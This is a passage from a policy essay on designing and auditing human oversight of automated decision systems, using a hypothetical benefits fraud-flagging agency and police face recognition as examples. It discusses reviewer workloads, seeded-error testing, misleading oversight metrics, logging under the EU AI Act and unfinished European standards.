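| Decide whether it was fraud | Investigator | Must speak to the claimant or record serious attempts to |
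| Hear appeals | Officer outside the fraud team | Can restore payments, and reads the evidence before the caseworker's conclusion |
| Check overall results | Audit team that doesn't report to the director of payments | Can suspend the system |
| Answer for the system | Director of payments | Controls the caseload and the contract |
| Pay for mistakes | Agency | Recovers money from the provider when the design was at fault |

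The caseworker keeps both the correction and explanation roles because only she knows what she relied on. Someone else decides whether the claimant committed fraud, because whoever judges intent shouldn't have a queue of other flags to review.

At ten minutes each, 150 flags take 25 hours to check, which is more than one person can do in a day. In this example, the flags come in bursts after employers file their quarterly wages, so the agency brings in three caseworkers from ordinary claims for those weeks. The people checking for suspicious claims therefore also spend most of the year looking at normal ones.

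If a claimant appeals within fourteen days and shows that she needs the benefit to pay her rent, she keeps receiving it until the appeal officer decides. Some dishonest claimants will exploit this, and the agency accepts the loss under the first tie-breaker.

The caseworker never pays compensation, and the agency disciplines her only for neglecting evidence she had the time and power to use. The agency repays what it owes and covers resulting losses, such as late-rent charges. Because European product liability law doesn't cover a purely financial loss like a stopped benefit, the agency has to write its claim against the provider into the purchase contract.

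Meanwhile, the audit team traces 300 of the wrong flags to averaged wages, and the agency starts collecting weekly records. Only 200 of the remaining 9,700 flags are now wrong, so the caseworker has to overcome odds of nearly 48 to 1 that a given flag is correct. The agency tests her again.

### Police face matching

Crootof and colleagues illustrate how to regulate a human in the loop with a case study of police using face recognition, for example to identify someone on a shop's security camera. They assume that a regulator wants a human there, and say explicitly that they aren't arguing for one.

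They find many reasons for involving a person. She might catch false matches, which are more common among women and people of colour, step in when the software fails, or slow surveillance down. More cynically, she might protect the system from a legal challenge. If the regulator's main fear is false arrest, correcting errors comes first, as it did for benefits.

At the second step, a caseworker can ask for a payslip, but an officer checking a face match often has only the two pictures that the software compared. Wrong matches also tend to look like the suspect, because the software searches a large database for the faces most similar to the one in the image.

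Green discusses evidence from London, where Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed police trials of live face recognition in 2018 and 2019. Of the 42 matches the researchers could assess, officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. The officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, 14 of whom had been misidentified.

The officers probably improved on the software, but nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were not the person the software had matched them to. A reviewer can pass the agency's accuracy test by removing more errors than she adds and still leave results much too unreliable for an arrest.

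A false match can also contaminate the evidence that is supposed to check it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after software matched a blurred security image with his old driving-licence photograph. Before the arrest, they showed a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor, who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft. She picked the man who looked most like the man in the video, as the software had. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

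The procedure therefore gives the police reviewer a smaller job than it gives the benefits caseworker. She can reject a match, but her confirmation only allows detectives to investigate further. An arrest needs evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as a phone record that places him at the scene. The reviewer shouldn't work on the investigation or know the suspect's criminal record, since either could make a weak match look stronger. The force is accountable for a wrongful arrest, and so is a detective who didn't obtain the independent evidence.

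Crootof and colleagues add requirements for the system around her. A government should buy only software that meets a minimum accuracy standard and that its makers have tested with human reviewers. Regulators should decide her training, whether she may be an outside contractor, and how secure her job is if she reports problems. Audits should begin before the police use the system and continue afterwards.

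None of this deals with the objection that face recognition gives the police too much power to follow people. Crootof and her co-authors doubt that a human in the loop would make the police more accountable or reduce racism in policing, and warn that regulators who add one could be accused of "ethics washing." More accurate software would strengthen the objection about police power, because a system that never confused two faces could track everybody.

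Someone other than the reviewer can best help resolve that dispute. Crootof and colleagues read recent Supreme Court decisions as suggesting that American police would need a warrant to track a person's location over time with face recognition, so a judge would have to approve the search first. An elected body should decide whether a police force may scan crowds at all, as Green proposes for government algorithms generally. Some scholars want to ban police use of face recognition outright. A city could reasonably ban live scanning, where a mistake leads police to stop someone within minutes, and still let detectives search for a face after a murder, when they have time to find other evidence.

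## Writing the requirement and checking that it works

Suppose the benefits agency's first draft of its rule reads: "All decisions supported by the system shall be subject to appropriate human oversight, with a human in the loop." The agency could comply by employing a caseworker who confirms 150 flags a day without reading them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that when a decision is said to have a "human in the loop," people should ask what effect that person has and whether there is evidence of it. An inspector could not answer either question from this draft.

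The version below puts the agency's decisions into words that an inspector can check. The figures are invented, like the agency.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Role | The caseworker reviews flags in order to find and clear honest claimants. She also gives each claimant a chance to reply and writes the reasons for the decision. |
| Powers | She may clear a flag without anyone's approval, or mark it "can't tell". No payment stops until she confirms the flag. |
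| Information | Her screen shows the entries that produced the flag, the claimant's wages week by week, and every document the claimant has sent. |
| Time | She has ten minutes per flag on average and may take longer over a difficult one. |
| Workload limit | She receives no more than 40 flags a day. Any others wait, and those claimants' payments continue. |
| Training | Before she reviews alone, she decides practice files with known answers and learns which ones she got wrong. |
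| Records | The agency keeps a record of what she saw, what she could do and what she decided until the time for appeals has passed and any appeal has ended. |
| Expected result | Caseworkers correct at least a third of wrong flags, and review leaves fewer wrong decisions than the system would alone. If a yearly test shows otherwise, the director publishes the result and changes or justifies the arrangement. |

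The second sentence of the workload limit is probably the most valuable one in the table, because it makes a backlog cost the agency money until somebody hires more staff. Otherwise, a manager facing a backlog would shorten the reviews, since doing so has no visible downside.

A target of one third is realistic, because the agency expects its caseworkers to catch only 180 of the 500 wrong flags, or 36%. The rule also needs the comparison with the system alone, because a caseworker could meet any detection target by clearing every flag. Once weekly wage records cut the wrong flags to 200, a caseworker who corrects a third of them will pass that comparison only if she wrongly clears fewer than 0.7% of the correct flags.

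Numbers like these will go out of date faster than a legislature can amend them. The law could define the role, its powers and what happens to a flag that nobody has reviewed, and leave the minutes and percentages to a regulation. The body that can change the regulation shouldn't also pay the caseworkers.

Gaube and colleagues offer a longer template, which covers the abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions of everyone involved, and how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two designated overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. A template is good at exposing such gaps on paper, but the designers tested this one themselves and didn't measure whether anyone oversaw a system better afterwards.

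### Three American models

Besides writing a good oversight clause, a government can regulate the person and the machine together. Crootof and colleagues describe three ways American regulators were doing this as of 2022.

The Federal Railroad Administration's rules specify how displays must be designed. For train control systems, including those that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident, designers must place displays as close as possible to the controls that affect them. Urgent information must go in the centre of the operator's view and less urgent information in the lower right-hand corner. Companies must also keep logs of hazards. Such specific rules work because drivers' cabs are much alike and the regulator knows in advance what drivers will need to see. Similar rules would suit a factory robot or an ambulance dispatch screen better than an AI agent whose interface changes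 every few months.

Nuclear regulation took its present form after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. No instrument measured how much water covered the reactor core. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

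Certain applicants for a permit to build a reactor must now show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", and a programme for improving emergency procedures and operator training. The regulation is short because the details on alarms, workstations and automation are in guidelines, which the commission can revise without rewriting the regulation. This kind of licensing suits a small number of large installations that differ from one another, since officials can examine each one before it opens. It is slow and expensive, and would be impractical for software that ten thousand small firms use.

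For some medical devices, such as machines that perform chest compressions, the FDA requires user tests to show that the intended user can use the device effectively. The FDA advises generally that an interface should be "logical and intuitive to use", and that manufacturers should consider whether somebody will use the device in a dark room, beside loud equipment or in a moving vehicle. Because this guidance is general, it can apply to products that vary widely and to users who vary even more. But the manufacturer runs the tests, and it has a reason to choose a quiet room and capable users.

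The 737 Max shows the danger of testing late. Boeing did not recommend simulator training for pilots of the plane until January 2020, after two crashes and after simulator tests had shown pilots using the wrong procedures in emergencies involving MCAS.

The benefits agency is closest to the medical-device model, because welfare offices differ in their claims, staff and software. Its test, however, needs files with known answers, because an observer can see a nurse press the wrong button but can't see whether the flag a caseworker confirms is correct. A country with only five or six large benefits systems could also feasibly license each one, much as Green proposes. Crootof and colleagues warn that all three models come from industries where failures kill people and expert agencies already exist, and that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. An eviction is less serious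 than a nuclear meltdown, but a faulty benefits system can cause thousands of evictions.

### What the usual measures hide

Managers look first at the override rate because the software already counts it. The agency estimates that its caseworkers should clear about 245 of 10,000 flags a year, made up of 180 wrong flags and 65 correct ones. That is an override rate of 2.5%, which would look too low to anyone who expects real scrutiny to produce frequent disagreement. After the switch to weekly wage records, the rate should fall to 1.4% even if the caseworkers are as good as before. The useful comparison is therefore between the actual rate and the rate the agency would expect, given its error rate and its last test. An override target would do harm because caseworkers could meet it by clearing flags at random.

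Average time per case is just as easy to collect and misread. A caseworker who closes nine files in a minute each and leaves a tenth open for 91 minutes over lunch averages ten minutes a file. A more informative measure is the share of files she confirms in under 40 seconds, the time it took to open a payslip in the earlier example. Even this measure stops working if she learns about it, because she can leave every file open for 41 seconds.

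Reversals on appeal at least involve somebody looking at the evidence again, but both their rate and their number can mislead. Under the agency's arrangement, 320 honest claimants lose their payments. Suppose 80 of them appeal and 64 win, while 120 claimants whom the system flagged correctly also appeal and lose. The reversal rate is 32%, although only 3.3% of the caseworkers' confirmations were wrong. The number of reversals understates the errors, because most of the 320 never appeal. Appeals also don't reveal which flags caseworkers wrongly cleared, because nobody appeals those decisions.

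The agency can measure wrong clearances by having investigators re-examine the flags that caseworkers cleared, about 245 files a year. It would have to reopen thousands to find the wrong flags that caseworkers confirmed.

### Seeded errors and how many it takes

A seeded error is a known wrong output that the agency places among real cases to measure whether reviewers catch it. Airport security software does something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The benefits agency could take the files of claimants that investigators have cleared, change the names and dates, and return them to the queue with a flag. It should tell caseworkers that it does this but not when, and make sure that confirming a seeded flag can't stop anybody's payment.

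The number of seeds depends on how precise the answer has to be. If *d* is the detection rate the agency expects and *m* is the margin of error it will accept, the number it needs for 95% confidence is roughly

1.96² × *d* × (1 − *d*) / *m*².

Suppose better screens and training have raised the detection rate to about 60%, and the agency wants to measure it to within ten percentage points. The formula gives 92.2, so the agency needs 93 seeded errors. If seeds make up 2% of the files, the caseworkers must review 4,650 files, nearly half of a year's flags, to get through them all. If they catch 56 of the 93, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The agency would need the same number of seeds for a rate near 40%. To narrow the margin to five points, it would need 369.

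Those 93 seeds are enough to measure the team's catch rate but too few to compare individual caseworkers. Split among four caseworkers, they come to about 23 each, which gives a margin of error of 20 points, so someone who catches 50% may be as good as someone who catches 70%. Disciplining the lowest scorer would therefore mostly punish bad luck.

Seeded errors tend to make reviewers look better than they are. The agency can seed only the kinds of error that somebody has already found. While Michigan's investigators were applying the same formula as the software, none of them would have thought to seed a file with averaged wages. Seeding also makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of what they are looking for when it appears more often. If 1% of real flags are wrong, adding 2% of seeds triples the share of files that contain a mistake. In an experiment published in 2005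 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Seeded claimants also can't answer the phone, so unless the agency has a colleague play the claimant, the test covers only what a caseworker can find in the file, even though she may do her best work on the phone.

### Differences between groups

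Clearing the same share of flags in each group can be unfair if one group has a higher share of wrong flags. Suppose 8,000 of the year's flags concern people born in the country, and 200 of those are wrong, while 2,000 concern people born abroad, and 300 of those are wrong. If caseworkers clear 5% of the flags in each group, they clear only 100 for people born abroad, so at least 200 honest people in that group lose their payments. They clear 400 for people born in the country, which is enough to include all 200 wrong flags.

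An unequal override rate could equally mean that the caseworkers are correcting a biased system. The agency has to measure detection rates and false override rates for each group and compare them, which takes more seeds. With 93 seeds in each group, the margin on the difference between two detection rates is about 14 points, so the test would detect gross unfairness but miss moderate unfairness. If the agency spread 93 seeds in proportion to the flags, only about 19 would go to the smaller group, for a margin of 22 points. The agency should therefore give the smaller group more than its proportional share.

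### Signs that review has stopped working

No single statistic proves that a reviewer has stopped providing real oversight. Most warning signs have at least one innocent explanation, so the agency needs a way to tell whether that explanation or another is correct.

| Sign | Possible causes | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers confirm nearly every flag | An accurate system; automation bias; fear of blame for overrides; no outside evidence | Seed errors, and have caseworkers decide some files without seeing the flag |
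| They confirm many files within seconds | Targets for closed files; too many flags; flags that are obviously right | Have somebody else review a sample of the fastest |
| Managers blame a caseworker for a fault her screen didn't show | An inquiry that stopped at the last person to touch the file | Give the same file, unlabelled, to her colleagues |
| Caseworkers keep making the same correction | Nobody passes corrections to people who can change the system | Ask the provider when it first heard of the fault |
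| Letters to different claimants give the same reasons | Caseworkers don't know what raised the flag; a fault that really is common | Rerun some files with different data and compare |
| Overrides drop after one reprimand | Caseworkers now protect themselves | Compare detection of seeded errors before and after |
| Caseworkers catch most seeded errors, but successful appeals rise | Seeds that don't resemble current errors; better advice for claimants | Make new seeds from the reversed decisions |

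When a caseworker has missed an error, the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for monitoring and intervening suggest an order for investigating why. Investigators would first check whether she had the relevant information, noticed it, and interpreted it correctly, then whether she was able to act and whether anything she could have done would have worked. Retraining her makes sense mainly if she didn't notice the information or misinterpreted it, and a badly designed screen can also cause either problem.

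Crootof and colleagues accept that some distrust of a system is useful, but warn that too much creates new problems. At the benefits agency, too much distrust would raise the false override rate, which is a risk if managers respond to near-total agreement by telling staff to trust the system less. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the common obstacles to oversight. If such a target is the cause, the agency should change it.

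An error that people keep correcting needs a different remedy. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic system could treat a doctor's report of one error differently from a practice head's report of a pattern, or from a hospital's decision about when to use the system. At the benefits agency, three caseworkers who each correct averaged wages once a week may never learn that they are all correcting the same fault. Someone with the power to get the formula changed has to receive all three reports.

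### What a log can prove

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A typical entry might read "14:02, flag 3117, confirmed, user 12". This shows that somebody logged in as user 12 clicked a button, but not whether they reviewed the flag. The light at Three Mile Island had a similar weakness, because it showed only that a command had been sent and the operators thought it had been carried out.

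According to Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a record used to establish a legal fact about a particular event must show which legal category the event belongs to and the relation on which the finding depends. For instance, to establish that a human could have intervened, the record must show that she had the authority to override at that moment and how long she had before the decision took effect. Making the log tamper-proof proves that nobody changed the entry afterwards, but it doesn't supply this information.

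The agency could record when the caseworker opened the file, which documents she opened, whether the button for clearing the flag worked, how many flags were waiting, and when the payment was due to stop. An inspector could then establish that she had no real chance to intervene in a given case, but not that she had read the payslip she opened. Logs are therefore better evidence of missing oversight than of actual oversight. Janssen claims only that this information is necessary, since a record can include all of it and still be incomplete or dishonest.

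It is almost a truism that people can't use a record to answer a question about something it leaves out, and Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if organisations' records already contained the missing information. The paper proposes an experiment, with no results yet, in which three panels of experts judge the same cases. One panel would have a plain log, one a log that also shows how events are connected, and one a log with the legal categories added. Investigators can also combine a thin log with staff rotas and interviews, but this can go badly. In Michigan, the parties were still disputing years later which fraud findings a person had made.

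Detailed logs put the caseworker under constant surveillance, and she will adapt to it. If she knows that her manager counts opened payslips, she will open them all. The agency could reduce both problems by keeping the detailed records for audits and appeals and denying access to the manager who assesses her performance.

### Europe's unfinished standards

The agency would have less to invent if Europe had finished its technical standards for the AI Act. The European Commission explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once a standard is listed in the Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A provider can comply another way, but must then show that its system meets the requirements.

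The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By 21 October 2026, they had completed one harmonised standard and were still developing the rest.

That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, but Digital Policy Alert dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October, so some accounts give the later month. It mainly supports Article 17, which covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their work. A well-organised provider is more likely to notice that caseworkers keep missing the same error, but meeting the standard doesn't show that the caseworkers can catch it.

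Human oversight now has its own draft standard, Part 3 of EN 18229. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE still expected Part 1 to cover oversight (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). Part 1 now covers logging and went out for comment on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the Part 3 draft on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The drafting committee still has to agree on a final text, and the Commission has to list it. For the quality-management standard, listing alone took three months after adoption.

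According to DIN's list of its contents, the draft covers reaction times, overloaded overseers, situations in which nobody could intervene in real time, and functions for overriding and reversing an output. It also covers both awareness of automation bias and testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a firm testing requirement would be an advance. Its value to the caseworker will depend on whether the test uses a realistic caseload. DIN describes the document as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. One section covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, but the agency will presumably still choose how many flags each caseworker gets.

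The draft international standard ISO/IEC 42105 also offers guidance on human oversight. Its German comment period closed in February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). An agency could borrow ideas from it, but following it wouldn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

Legislators left much of Article 14's detail to these committees, so it matters who can follow their work. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards. Price is also a small obstacle, since a claimants' group would have had to pay at least €105.20 to read the German edition of the oversight draft.

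An agency buying a fraud system now can't wait for the final text, but it can write its own test into the purchase contract. It can withhold part of the price until its caseworkers, reviewing 40 flags a day on the provider's interface, have caught an agreed share of deliberately planted errors.
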